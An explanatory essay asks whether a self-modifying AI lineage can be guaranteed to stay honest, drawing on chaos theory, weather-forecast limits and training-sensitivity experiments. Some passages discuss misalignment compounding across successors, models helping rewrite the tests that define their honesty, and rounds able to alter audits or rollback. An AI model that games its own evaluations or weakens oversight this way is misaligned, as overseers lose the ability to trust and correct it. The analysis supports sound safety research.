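# Can initial design choices guarantee a system's properties after long self-modification?

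## What would count as a guarantee for a system that changes itself

Self-modification is any change that an AI system makes, or helps to make, to its own weights, code, memory, tools or training. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.) It also includes building a successor. People choose the data, the training objective and the rules that the first system should follow. After that, the systems themselves make a growing share of the choices, and it is not obvious how much of the original design will remain after many modifications.

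Suppose a company trains a language model to be honest, and the model gives misleading answers to 2% of the questions on the company's own long test. The model then helps train its successor by writing some of the code, selecting training examples and grading practice answers. The successor does the same for the next model, and so on a thousand times. Will the thousandth model be honest?

A round is one change of this kind, after which the changed system helps make the next change. The rounds produce a sequence of models called a lineage. A property is a yes-or-no condition or a measured quantity that each model in the lineage either keeps or loses. Honesty, for example, can be the condition that under 5% of answers mislead, or it can be the percentage of answers that mislead. A guarantee is a justified statement that a property holds for a stated number of rounds, with certainty or with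 a stated probability, under stated assumptions. A good test score for the first model is far from enough to justify such a statement.

### The process and its rule

Mathematicians have a standard way of writing down anything that changes step by step:

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

Here x(t) is the system's full state after t rounds, consisting of its weights, code, memory, tools and training data. F is the rule that turns one state into the next. The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), ... is the trajectory.

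A toy rule illustrates the other terms. Suppose that each model filters out bad training examples and so passes on only half of its own share of misleading answers, but that every round also adds one percentage point of new ones. A lineage that starts at 6% goes to 4%, 3%, 2.5% and approaches 2%, while one that starts at zero climbs toward the same value. That value is an attractor, a state or set of states that trajectories settle into. Now suppose that the filter works only while the share is below 20%, and that above this line the share climbs. The attractor's basin, the set of starting states that lead to it, is then every share below 20%.

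An invariant is a quantity or condition that every step leaves unchanged. If the company keeps its test questions in a file that no round can alter, the file's contents are an invariant. If an intruder changes the file once, nothing restores it, whereas a lineage in the attractor's basin drifts back to 2% after an outside disturbance.

Real training also depends on fresh data, user feedback and a random seed, the number that determines the run's random choices. The same model may therefore have many possible successors, which is why most guarantees worth discussing involve a probability.

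So far the rule has stayed fixed, as the law of gravity does while a planet moves. In a self-modifying lineage, a round can also change the rule. Suppose a model rewrites the filter to make it faster, and the new version is slightly worse than having no filter. Each model now passes on 1.1 times its own misleading share, plus the usual one point. When the change is made, the share is still 2% and the model passes its honesty test. Ten rounds later the share is 21%, which is outside the basin, and restoring the old filter no longer helps.

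Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, split the process into two equations for this reason. In slightly adapted notation:

h(t+1) = A(h(t), B(t), E(t+1))

(B(t+1), U(t+1)) = U(t)(B(t), h(t+1), R(t+1))

The policy h is what the system does when it gets a task, and the learning process A updates it from new experience E. B stands for the choices that govern learning, such as which examples to train on. U is the procedure that revises those choices using feedback R. It appears on both sides of the second equation because the current procedure produces its own replacement. Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. An instruction to run the tests first changes h. A new rule for picking training examples that includes more corrected mistakes changes B. Replacing the method that proposes such rules with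 a search over several candidates changes U, and therefore every later revision.

One can recover the plain form by moving the rule into the state. Let x include B and U, and let F be the fixed procedure that runs whatever x contains. This is correct but helps little, because the difficulty moves from a changing rule to a state whose behaviour is hard to foresee. F is about as informative as a processor's manual, from which nobody could work out what a given program will do.

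Testing one update does not provide evidence about later updates. Pu and colleagues ask for separate evidence on the single change, on the successors that inherit it, and on any revised procedure for making changes. Evidence on a revised procedure has to come from running the old and new procedures under comparable conditions and comparing the updates they produce. The studies of reused improvement procedures that Pu and colleagues reviewed measured gains in ability more directly than whether constraints survived.

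### Kinds of property, kinds of claim

How much one can hope to guarantee depends on how fine-grained the property is. The most demanding property is exact behaviour, meaning the exact words the thousandth model will use to answer a given question. Statistical behaviour is coarser, since two models that never produce the same sentence may still mislead on the same share of ten thousand questions. A fixed constraint is a condition that controls outside the model enforce whatever it outputs, for instance that no model can write to the test file, or that training a successor requires keys held by two people. Such a constraint can hold for a thousand rounds and do little good, since a model that cannot change the test may still score perfectly on it and mislead on all other questions.

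Each of these needs a fixed standard of measurement. If each model helps to write the test that defines honesty, a lineage can score 98% indefinitely while the meaning of "honesty" slowly changes. Pu and colleagues raise the same worry about capability, where a higher score may reflect only a change in what the test measures once a system revises its own evaluation criteria.

People who say that a system "will stay honest" may have any of four claims in mind:

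1. The property holds for ever: every model in the lineage meets the standard, however long the lineage runs.
2. The property holds for N rounds with probability at least 1 − d, where d is the risk that the designers accept.
3. The average of the property stays within stated bounds over the lineage, though single models may fall outside them.
4. The property holds as long as someone keeps checking, and repairs or rejects the models that fail.

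A claim about the average can hold even if ten models in a thousand are thoroughly dishonest. That failure rate may be tolerable for spelling mistakes, but not for dishonesty in a model that could use its one bad round to rewrite the training of every later model, after which the average would soon get worse too. A claim that relies on checking requires a checker who can recognise a failure and has the power to act on it for as long as the lineage runs. If a round can also alter the audit or the means of restoring an earlier version, the checking is part of the state being modified and needs its own guarantee.

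### How small risks compound

Suppose that every round carries the same chance p of losing the property, that the rounds are independent, and that a lineage never regains what it has lost. The chance that the property survives N rounds is then

(1 − p)^N

For small p this is very close to e^(−pN), so the survival chance depends almost entirely on the product pN. A failure chance of one in a million per round leaves a survival chance of about 37% after a million rounds. For the lineage of a thousand models, a failure chance of 1% per round leaves about 0.004%, and one in a thousand leaves about 37% again. To be 99% sure of the thousandth model, the designers need p to be about one in 100,000. They cannot work out such a number by inspecting a design, and testing would take about three million independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that p is below one in a million.

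If the chance p of losing the property in each round is constant and above zero, the probability that the property survives falls to zero over an endless run. A claim for all time therefore needs either a p of exactly zero, which requires a proof, or a p that shrinks fast enough for its sum over all rounds to stay finite. If p is 1% in the first round and halves each time, the property survives forever with a probability above 98%. If p is instead 1% divided by the number of the round, the sum grows without limit and the property is certain to fail eventually. But the probability of survival would take about 10^30 rounds to fall to one half, which most designers would accept, so a claim for N rounds is usually the one worth having.

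All three assumptions behind the formula can be wrong, which can make the true chance of survival higher or lower than the formula gives. Failures in different rounds may be correlated. If a single hidden flaw determines whether every round fails or none does, the chance of surviving a million rounds is 1 − p, or nearly 100%, compared with 37% if failures are independent. Even if we don't know how failures are related, the chance of survival is at least 1 − pN. This bound is useful when pN is small but uninformative once pN reaches one.

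The chance p may also rise from round to round. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors" and grow more frequent. This would be worse than the compounding in the formula, which keeps p constant. If p starts at one in a million and doubles every fifty rounds, the probability of survival drops below one half at about round 660, whereas with a constant p it would still be above 99.9%.

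Recovery can offset the loss of a property. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of losing honesty in each round, and a dishonest lineage has a one in ten chance of regaining it. In the long run, the lineage is honest in 99% of its rounds (0.1/(0.1 + 0.001)). The chance of a thousand rounds without a lapse is still only 37%, so a high long-run average doesn't make unbroken honesty likely.

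### How far AI takes part in its own development

The thousand-model lineage is a thought experiment, but its first rounds are under way. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they use their computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work, as 杨 explained on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic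 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The share was under 1% in February. Claude did not run fully on its own in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's June essay says this point has not been reached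 and is not inevitable. Anthropic's Jack Clark describes a near future in which each version of Claude might build the next with no human involved, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

These are the laboratories' own figures, and lines of code or hours of agent time are loose measures of influence over a successor. They do show that people are still involved in every round and that their attention is getting scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for each employee hour, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The number of rounds so far depends on what one counts. Counting released models gives a few dozen at most. Edits to an agent's memory, prompts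 or tools are also rounds, and a busy agent could make a thousand of them quickly.

### Why look to weather science

No one has watched a lineage of AI models for a thousand rounds, but weather forecasters have spent decades working with a system of the form x(t+1) = F(x(t)). Its state is the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture of the whole atmosphere, and small errors in measuring that state grow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, explains that where such errors grow fast enough, no intelligence can make some predictions reliably, so a cleverer designer would not solve the problem. Statistics of the motion may still be predictable. Some control also remains possible, but anyone who wants to steer the weather has to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainty builds up. These three findings correspond fairly well to claims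 about exact behaviour, claims about statistical behaviour, and claims that depend on continued checking.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that slight differences when an AI starts to revise itself can lead to vastly different outcomes. In that respect, self-modifying AI would resemble the weather. The supplement supports this with an analogy to people who trace their adult outlook to a single thought at the age of six or so, which is only suggestive. It also expects an AI that modifies itself for long enough to settle into a "reflective equilibrium" in which its core preferences hardly change. In the terms above, that equilibrium is an attractor, and there would be many of them, with small differences deciding which basin a lineage starts in. Weather differs from this because two forecasts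 that have drifted apart still move through the same range of possible weather and so share a climate, whereas two lineages in different basins would have no such common average.

On the other side, AI Impacts points out that engineers tend to design chaos out of what they build, because predictable things are easier to plan with. For example, they can make a solid part run on a track, which they cannot do with a fluid. A training process is also engineered, so its designers may be able to constrain it somewhat. Weather forecasters cannot constrain the atmosphere, but they have an advantage over AI developers because the laws of physics do not change between forecasts.

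## Sensitive dependence and the limits of weather forecasts

The weather follows fixed laws, but it cannot be predicted far ahead. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered why in the early 1960s, when he repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather. According to the American Physical Society, he typed in .506 from a printout that showed only three decimals, while the computer's memory held .506127. He assumed that the difference was too small to matter, but the new run drifted away from the old one until the two had nothing in common.

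Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, proved that something like this must happen in a large class of systems. He took a system with fixed rules whose state stays within bounds, and a trajectory that keeps returning close to states it has visited before. If small disturbances to this trajectory always stayed small, then whenever it returned very close to an old state, it would follow its old course closely and nearly repeat itself. A trajectory that never settles into repetition must therefore be unstable, so some states imperceptibly close to it lead somewhere else. Weather does not repeat itself, and nobody can measure it perfectly, so Lorenz concluded that an acceptable forecast of its exact state in the distant future "may well be impossible".

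The theory does not determine how soon forecasts fail, as Lorenz (1975) acknowledged. Most estimates come from running a model from two or more similar states and measuring how fast the runs separate, a practice that Lorenz (1982) describes.

### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

A system has sensitive dependence if tiny differences between two starting states grow until the two trajectories are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The weak form requires only that some fixed distance exists such that, however close to a given state one looks, at least one neighbour there eventually ends up farther away than that distance. The growth may be slow, and nearly all neighbours may stay close. In the strong form, which people usually have in mind when they speak of chaos, almost all neighbours separate, and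 they do so exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(Lt)

Here d(t) is the distance between the two trajectories after t steps, and L is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a very small difference grows or shrinks. Small differences grow if L is positive and shrink toward zero if it is negative. An exponent of 0.69 per step means differences double with each step.

L is an average, so estimating it accurately takes long sequences (Roussel, 2019, *Sensitive dependence on initial conditions in maps*). An error can grow very unevenly from step to step. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five successive steps multiply an error by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2. The error ends up 32 times larger, an average of one doubling per step, even though it shrank in the third step. The exponential law applies only while the error is small. Once the error is about as large as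 the difference between two randomly chosen states, it stops growing, and meteorologists say it has saturated.

Sensitive dependence is different from randomness. Lorenz's program involved no chance, so if he had typed in all six decimals, the computer would have repeated the earlier run exactly. In a random process, identical starts can lead to different results.

Chaos requires a rule that stretches small differences and also folds the trajectories back into a limited range, so that they keep mixing. Stretching alone produces only ordinary instability. The encyclopedia uses the rule x → 1.1x as a counterexample to loose definitions of chaos. Its exponent is positive (ln 1.1, about 0.095), and the difference between two starting values doubles in a little over seven steps. But x grows just as fast, so a forecast that begins 1% off is still 1% off after a thousand steps. The faulty filter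 that passes on 1.1 times a model's share of misleading answers is unstable in this way, and its course is easy to predict.

A system also doesn't have to be complicated to be chaotic. The next example is chaotic, and its rule fits on one line. A mechanical watch has more than a hundred parts but isn't chaotic. If its owner sets it a minute slow, it will still be about a minute slow next week.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

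Suppose that a forecast starts with an error d(0) and is useful until its error reaches some tolerance. Setting d(T) equal to the tolerance in the exponential law and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

T = (1/L) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because the initial error appears only inside a logarithm, doubling T requires squaring the ratio of tolerance to initial error. If a ratio of a thousand is enough for one week, two weeks require a ratio of a million.

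The map x → 4x(1 − x), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another in the same range, illustrates this. The two runs below start 0.001 apart, and the differences between them were computed before rounding.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
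| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

Eight doublings of 0.001 would give 0.256, close to the actual 0.271. The difference shrinks in the third step because the map multiplies a small error at x by |4 − 8x|, which is 4 at either end of the range but close to zero near the middle.

A change of variable shows why the average factor is exactly two. If x is written as sin²(πθ), where θ is between 0 and 1, then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ), which is sin²(2πθ). Each step of the map therefore doubles θ, along with any error in it, and drops the whole-number part. So L is ln 2, about 0.69. In binary, each step moves every digit of θ one place to the left and drops the first. A forecaster who knows the first thirty binary digits of the starting θ loses one with each step and has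 none left after thirty steps.

An initial error of 10^-10 has to grow by a factor of a billion to reach 0.1. If the error doubles at each step, this takes about 30 steps, because 2^30 is about a billion. Making the initial value a thousand times more precise adds only about 10 steps, because 2^10 is about a thousand.

Suppose each round of self-modification doubled small differences. To predict the thousandth model to within 0.1, its designers would have to know the first one to within about 10^-302. Standard 64-bit numbers hold about 16 significant digits, enough for about 50 rounds. If differences doubled only once every hundred rounds, there would be only ten doublings by the thousandth model, and knowing the first one to within one part in ten thousand would be enough. The growth rate therefore matters far more than the initial precision, and what that rate is for AI training is an empirical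 question.

### Errors that climb from small scales to large

The horizon formula gives reason for optimism about weather forecasts. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts a 1972 talk in which Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would add ten days to the forecast. Each further tenfold improvement would add another ten days.

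The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from storms thousands of kilometres across to clouds and the small eddies inside them. Forecast errors double faster for clouds than for storms, and faster still for eddies. An error in a small eddy soon spoils the forecast of the cloud around it, and then the forecast of the storm. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller cannot extend this limit. With values chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, his model put the limit at about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

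Palmer's version of the sum behind this claim starts with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller motions, but suppose that errors in those motions grow twice as fast. The finer grid then adds only half of the original seven days, or 3.5 days, to the forecast. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Infinitely many halvings give a total of 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), which is 14 days.

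For real fluids the ratio between successive terms depends on how the energy of the motion is spread over the different sizes. Physicists describe this by an energy spectrum E(k), where k is the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies. A lecture by ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, goes through the argument. The only way to combine k and E(k) into a time is

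t(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

This is roughly the time that an eddy takes to turn over once, and the argument assumes that an error needs about this long to spread to eddies twice as large. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), then t(k) is proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2), so each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−(3−p)/2). In three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, and the factor is 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. The time for an error to climb all the way from infinitely small eddies to the largest, whose turnover time is t₀, is then

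T = t₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...) = t₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 t₀

If the largest eddies are 5,000 kilometres across and take five days to turn over, the turnover times add up to about thirteen and a half days. The first ten terms, down to eddies of about ten kilometres, make up 99% of that total. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by about three hours.

The sum converges only if p is below 3. At p = 7/3 the total is about 4.8 turnover times. At p = 3 every step takes equally long and the sum is infinite, so sufficiently accurate initial conditions would again allow a forecast for any date.

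Popular accounts tend to treat Lorenz's two results as one. Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue from the historical record in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean his 1969 claim. The two claims have different consequences for anyone who hopes to secure a distant outcome by careful preparation. In a system like the map above, or the three equations Lorenz studied in 1963, some finite precision is enough to forecast any given date, and each gain in precision extends the forecast a little. In a system of the kind he proposed in 1969, more precision helps at first, but beyond a certain point it extends the forecast by almost nothing, and only a perfect start would be enough to go further. Palmer illustrates the difference between a tiny error and no error with a maggot in an apple. The smaller the part of the maggot you find, the more of it you have already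 eaten, but if you find none, there may never have been one.

No one has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids such as air, have this finite limit. Palmer links the question to the Millennium Prize Problem of whether these equations always have smooth, unique solutions in three dimensions. Mathematicians have an answer in two dimensions, and it seems at first to contradict Lorenz. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) starts from Olga Ladyzhenskaya's proof that solutions of the two-dimensional equations depend continuously on the starting state. The error at any chosen time is at most some constant times the initial error, so a small enough initial error gives a good forecast for that time.

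Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at the constant. If p is below 3, the constant grows exponentially as a model includes finer motions, and levels off only at the tiny scales where viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths out the flow. Atmospheric models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse to reach those scales. An unlimited forecast horizon may therefore exist mathematically but be of no use to forecasters. Palmer, Döring and Seregin similarly judge that, in the three-dimensional atmosphere, the finite limit holds for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales where viscosity takes over. They also describe the effect as intermittent. On some days small errors hardly spread, and forecasters can recognise such days in advance.

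Lorenz's calculation has a well-known weakness, which Rotunno and Snyder explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008). He used a two-dimensional equation but emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum, whereas theory and observation favour −3 for motions the size of weather systems. Lorenz expected the finite limit to disappear at −3. When Leung and colleagues reran his model with that spectrum, the time until the error saturated still fell by about 3% with each halving of size. In five pairs of runs with the full two-dimensional equation, it fell by about 15%. Both declines are much smaller than the 37% for a −5/3 spectrum, but either keeps the sum finite. Leung and colleagues could not explain why their result for this borderline case differed from Lorenz's. An earlier dissent, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), used the two-dimensional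 equations for a fluid without viscosity to argue that interactions among many motions can make the largest ones more predictable.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined the starting errors in forecasts of two winter storms and found that most of the error was in the largest motions. They concluded that such errors may often limit forecasts more than errors that spread from the smallest scales, such as those caused by a butterfly. If so, better measurements could still improve today's forecasts a good deal before they reach the limit Lorenz described.

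### Measuring the limit with full weather models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, quantified both parts of this account using ECMWF's operational model, which had grid boxes about nine kilometres wide and more than 900 million grid points. For each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran ten 20-day forecasts from slightly different states, with differences as large as the real uncertainty about the weather that day. They then repeated the forecasts with differences one tenth as large. All runs used the same model without random terms, so the forecasts diverged only because their starting states differed.

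The differences saturated after 10 to 12 days with realistic initial uncertainty and after 14 to 15 days with a tenth of it. A stricter measure is the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal weather. Meteorologists call a forecast skilful when this correlation is above 0.6. It fell to that level after about 10 days for the realistic starts and after 13 to 15 days for the better ones. Forecasters could gain up to five days, and halving the initial error would gain them about two. Small features become unpredictable much sooner, even with the better starts. Errors saturated within three days for motions under 200 kilometres and within ten days for those under 1,000.

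The harder question is what still better measurements would bring. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with an equation that goes back to Lorenz, in which ε is the error energy as a share of its maximum:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The term aε describes errors in weather systems that grow in proportion to their own size. The term b stands for errors that keep arriving from small scales, such as those of thunderstorms. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth at saturation. One can solve the equation for the time that the error takes to grow from ε₀ to a tolerance ε₁:

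T = 1/(a + b) × ln[ (aε₁ + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((aε₀ + b)(1 − ε₁)) ]

If b is zero and both errors are small, this is the horizon formula with a in place of L, and T grows without limit as ε₀ shrinks. If b is above zero, T stays finite even when ε₀ is zero. So b determines which of Lorenz's two limits applies. With the fitted values, b made little difference at today's level of uncertainty but a large difference at a tenth of that level. Zhang and colleagues also drew the curve for an initial error of 10^-10 and found it almost identical to the curve for a tenfold reduction. They estimated that reducing the error further might extend the forecast by only hours or even minutes.

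That last estimate is extrapolated from simulations of two levels of initial error, using an equation that always gives a finite limit when b is positive. The first gain, of three to five days, comes directly from the simulations and deserves more confidence. Errors also grew at a similar pace in an American model with three-kilometre boxes, which gives it some support, although the amount of computing required limited that test to one pair of ten-day runs.

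In a published comment, Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected to the study's method and experiments, especially its treatment of model error, the differences between the model's rules and the atmosphere's. They also suggested that a simple formula with a few parameters could provide such estimates. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. They are right about the definition, but a limit measured in a model applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow in the same way in both. Zhang and colleagues had themselves written that future models might change the estimate, most likely lowering it, because finer models include more small-scale instabilities.

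### Weather models that learned from data

A newer kind of weather model contains no equations of physics. These models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and many of their forecasts rival those of physics-based models. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the growth of tiny errors. They started forecasts from two estimates of the same day's weather that differed only within measurement error, then repeated the test with the difference divided by a thousand. The tiny differences grew very fast at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's 1969 argument predicts, but they grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather, where Selz and Craig found no sign of a butterfly effect.

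Palmer has a plausible explanation. At the scale of a few kilometres, estimates of the weather are almost as wrong as they can be from the outset, so errors there have no room to grow, and the data used to train a model contain no examples of such growth. Tests of more models have given broadly similar results. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several and found none that reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth and no sign of any limit to prediction. In others, errors grew fast at first, but only because of numerical noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026) reported a test of four recent models that forecast probabilities instead of a single outcome. In these, errors spread to larger scales, but very small errors still grew too slowly at the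 start.

A learned model can therefore predict next week's weather well and still be badly wrong about how sensitive the weather is to small changes in its starting state. This complicates the most direct challenge to the two-week limit, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would let GraphCast, another machine-learned model, follow the real weather for much longer than two weeks.

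The researchers started GraphCast from the standard reconstruction of the weather at a given time in 2020 and compared its forecast with the actual weather. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, changed all of them slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times. They first fitted two days of weather and then extended the period by three days at a time, up to 14 days. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such reconstructions.

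For all 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, the error after ten days fell by at least 77%, and by 86% on average. Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. The correlation of these forecasts with the real weather stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days, and remained statistically better than that of the unadjusted forecasts up to day 33. They also ruled out the possibility that the improved forecasts scored well only because they were smoother.

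They take these results to suggest that errors in large-scale motions come mainly from errors in the large-scale starting state, and that fast-growing small-scale errors affect them only weakly. GraphCast's grid boxes were about a hundred kilometres wide, so it could not represent thunderstorms. They argue that if thunderstorms regularly ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should have let GraphCast forecast accurately for a month.

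The results are compatible with sensitive dependence, however. Someone who already knows forty successive values of the map x → 4x(1 − x) can find a starting value that reproduces them by choosing enough of its digits. Here too, longer fits needed finer adjustments. Vonich and Hakim could fit 14 days with 32-bit numbers but needed 64-bit numbers to reach 32 days. GraphCast is chaotic, with small differences that double in about a day. A tiny change at the start can therefore have a large effect on its forecast three weeks later, and the search may have found changes that compensate for GraphCast's own flaws and for disturbances it cannot represent.

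A test with a second model suggests that much of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. If the adjustments had only brought the starting state closer to the truth, they should have helped another good model about as much. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, when GraphCast's fell by 62%, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather has a finer grid and could not use all the adjusted quantities. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments mix real corrections with compensation for GraphCast's errors. Forecasters usually try to separate model error from initial error with ensembles.

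The search that found each of these starting states also used the following weeks of weather, which a forecaster does not have. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such states in real time. The designers of a self-modifying system would be in the forecaster's position. Even if some version of the first model would lead to an honest thousandth one, they would have to identify that version before the first round.

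## Whether AI training amplifies small differences

The comparison with weather is useful only if AI training also makes small differences grow. Researchers can test this more directly than meteorologists can, because they can copy a network exactly, change one copy slightly and train both. Most experiments so far cover a single training run, which is at most one round of self-modification.

A training run is itself a repeated map. The network usually starts with random weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates the loss (a number for how wrong the network's answers are) and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. If θ stands for all the weights and ξ for the random choices, then

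θ(t+1) = M(θ(t), ξ(t))

Sources of randomness in training include the order of the examples and the tiny rounding differences that ordinary hardware produces. A training step is far smaller than a round of self-modification, since one training run can take more than a hundred thousand steps.

### Nudging one copy of a network

Two runs can end differently because their random choices differed or because the map M amplifies small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the second cause with this procedure:

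1. Choose a starting network, with either random or pre-trained weights.
2. Train it for a chosen number of steps.
3. Copy it and add a small nudge to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same examples in the same order, on hardware set to round identically.
5. Measure how different the two networks have become.

Without a nudge the two copies stayed exactly identical, so any gap at the end came from the nudge.

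The distance between the two sets of weights is an imperfect measure of that gap, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes many weights and no answers. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the loss barrier. They blended the final weights θ and θ′ of the two networks in different proportions α and calculated the loss ℓ of each blend:

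barrier = the largest value of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′), for α between 0 and 1

Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.13. If every blend of the two also has a loss of 0.13, the barrier is zero and the networks lie in the same valley of the loss. If the half-and-half blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.37, and training has taken the networks to different solutions.

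The main tests used a small image-recognition network. Changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their size led to large barriers between the trained copies. Kwok and colleagues then changed fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single one was enough. This change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same network twice. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

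The same effect appears in language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a model's pre-training from the same seed. The new model and the original agreed on which harmful requests to refuse only slightly more than the original and a model from a different seed did.

The sensitivity fell quickly during training. The same nudges produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through the run. After the halfway point, only nudges about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. In the atmosphere, by contrast, a small error in next month's weather will grow about as fast as one in today's. Using fewer, wider layers also made networks more stable, as did starting training with a longer period of smaller steps, but even the two together did not remove the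 sensitivity at the start.

Pre-trained networks were more stable by orders of magnitude. In one test, Kwok and colleagues took a network trained to sort photographs into a hundred categories and trained it further on a different set with ten. The two copies ended up 39.4 units apart in their weights after a nudge of 0.001% at the start of this second stage, and 40.4 units apart after a nudge a thousand times larger. In both cases the barrier was zero to two decimal places, so the copies had stayed in the same valley despite moving apart.

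Longer pre-training sometimes made models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained version had the largest barriers. A newer model with a billion weights, fine-tuned on school mathematics, could also become less stable with longer pre-training. Kwok and colleagues suspect that heavy pre-training can fit a model too closely to its original data and make it brittle.

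### Why the weather formula does not carry over

A network with one weight w shows how the gap between two copies with slightly different weights could grow exponentially. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. One step turns w into (1 − ηh)w, so it also multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the gap halves at each step. If h is −5, the weight sits on a ridge and the gap grows by half at each step. The size of the gap grows just as fast if h is 25, because each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther up the other side.

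If such growth continued at a steady rate, the gap would grow exponentially, as small errors do in a weather model. Kwok and colleagues followed the gap through whole training runs and found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. The curves for small and large nudges were almost indistinguishable.

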